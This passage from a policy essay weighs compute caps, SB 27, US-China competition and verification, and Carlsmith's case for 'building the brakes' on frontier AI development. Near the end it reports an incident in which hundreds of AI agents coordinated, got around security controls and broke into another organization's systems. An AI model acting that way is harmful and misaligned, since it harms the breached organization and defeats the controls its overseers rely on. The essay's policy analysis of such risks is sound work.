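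Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can perfectly separate capabilities research from other work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than leave out work that speeds up AI. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They allow exceptions so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety and on serving the public, but they would drop the exceptions for narrow safety work or product development if these proved too hard to judge.

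The August proposals avoid part of the problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company would gain little by hiding a valuable discovery in that work, since its rivals could read it. But publication would spread any useful discovery, including to developers the regulation doesn't cover. A broad definition could also discourage research that makes AI both safer and more capable.

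### Foreign competition

The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would catch up. josefely argues that a unilateral slowdown would fail for game-theoretic reasons, despite public support for slower progress. If American companies were six months ahead and a cap halved their pace, Chinese rivals who continued as before would catch up in a year.

Lifland and colleagues reply that American pacing would slow China too, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. If the Chinese companies' pace fell by a quarter, they would need two years to catch up instead of one. That weakens the objection, but the American lead would still shrink. The reply also holds only while Chinese developers depend heavily on American work.

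An international agreement would avoid this, but the United States and China would both have to want one and be able to verify compliance. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, or it might convince Chinese leaders that pacing is meant to hold their country back.

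Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation by giving each country more confidence in the other. But the technology isn't ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers run again for permitted work, such as serving customers, so countries would give up much less by keeping an agreement.

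### The cost if the skeptics are right

If no explosion is coming, a cap delays useful progress without preventing a disaster. At half speed, a company loses six months of progress every year, and patients and scientists who would benefit from better AI wait longer. These losses would be very large under a permanent cap but much smaller under a one-year cap, especially if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that firms take decades to adapt to new technology. The compute would also remain in use. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get more than twice as much of it as before.

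The cap on research compute in SB 27 slows a company whether or not its feedback loop is strong. The bill's delay on internal use barely slows a company if AI improves slowly, because a nine-month-old model is then almost as good as a new one. Somebody who thinks an explosion is unlikely but possible should therefore prefer the delay, which would have most of its effect during an explosion.

Narayanan is skeptical of a near-term intelligence explosion but open to some limits on AI. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even after AI can do every clearly specified task, because the work between tasks is hard to formalize, and he thinks this helps people stay in control. AI improving itself without human involvement could weaken that control, and he considers it a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence.

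Almost every conversation about AI safety that Smith hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to limit the pace of frontier AI development to prevent an intelligence explosion. He has come to suspect that this is the wrong way to frame AI safety.

Events in 2026 give that suspicion some support. In the Hugging Face incident, according to a lawyer quoted by Newsweek, hundreds of AI agents coordinated, got around security controls and broke into another organization's systems. This happened without an intelligence explosion. Shifting compute from research to customers would do little to prevent similar incidents, and by itself could increase the number of agents in use. Larsen and Dean's example, however, also devotes more compute to detecting misuse. If the danger depends mainly on what AI can do, a slowdown only postpones it, and regulators need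 rules about security and deployment whatever the pace. Speed still matters, because people need time to write those rules and find out whether they work.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also argues for restraint on the grounds that developers need time to make each new generation of AI safe, even if AI does most of the safety research. He says that opponents who admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down are in effect answering, "then our plan is to die".

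He is much less sure that restraint would work in practice. International limits could concentrate power in a few governments or projects, or give ground to authoritarian states. A badly run slowdown could cause a backlash without making anyone safer, or let unused progress build up and arrive all at once. Deciding when AI development may safely continue is also a separate problem from stopping it, and might require rival countries to share algorithms they want to keep secret.

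Carlsmith concludes that people should above all try hard to make restraint an option, which he calls "building the brakes". This part of the case depends least on how likely an explosion is. Someone who gives an explosion a 10% chance may reasonably oppose a 15% cap today and still want a tested way to impose one within weeks if the evidence changes.

Audited compute disclosures are the least burdensome part of such a system. Companies would have to do some engineering work and give up some secrecy, but research needn't slow at all. The disclosures would also supply some of the evidence that both sides lack, because the logs in Larsen and Dean's plan would record most of what is needed to work out how compute is split between experiments and AI labor. Under SB 27 as introduced, independent checks of those figures would begin more than a year after the date by which the AI Futures Project's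 forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher.
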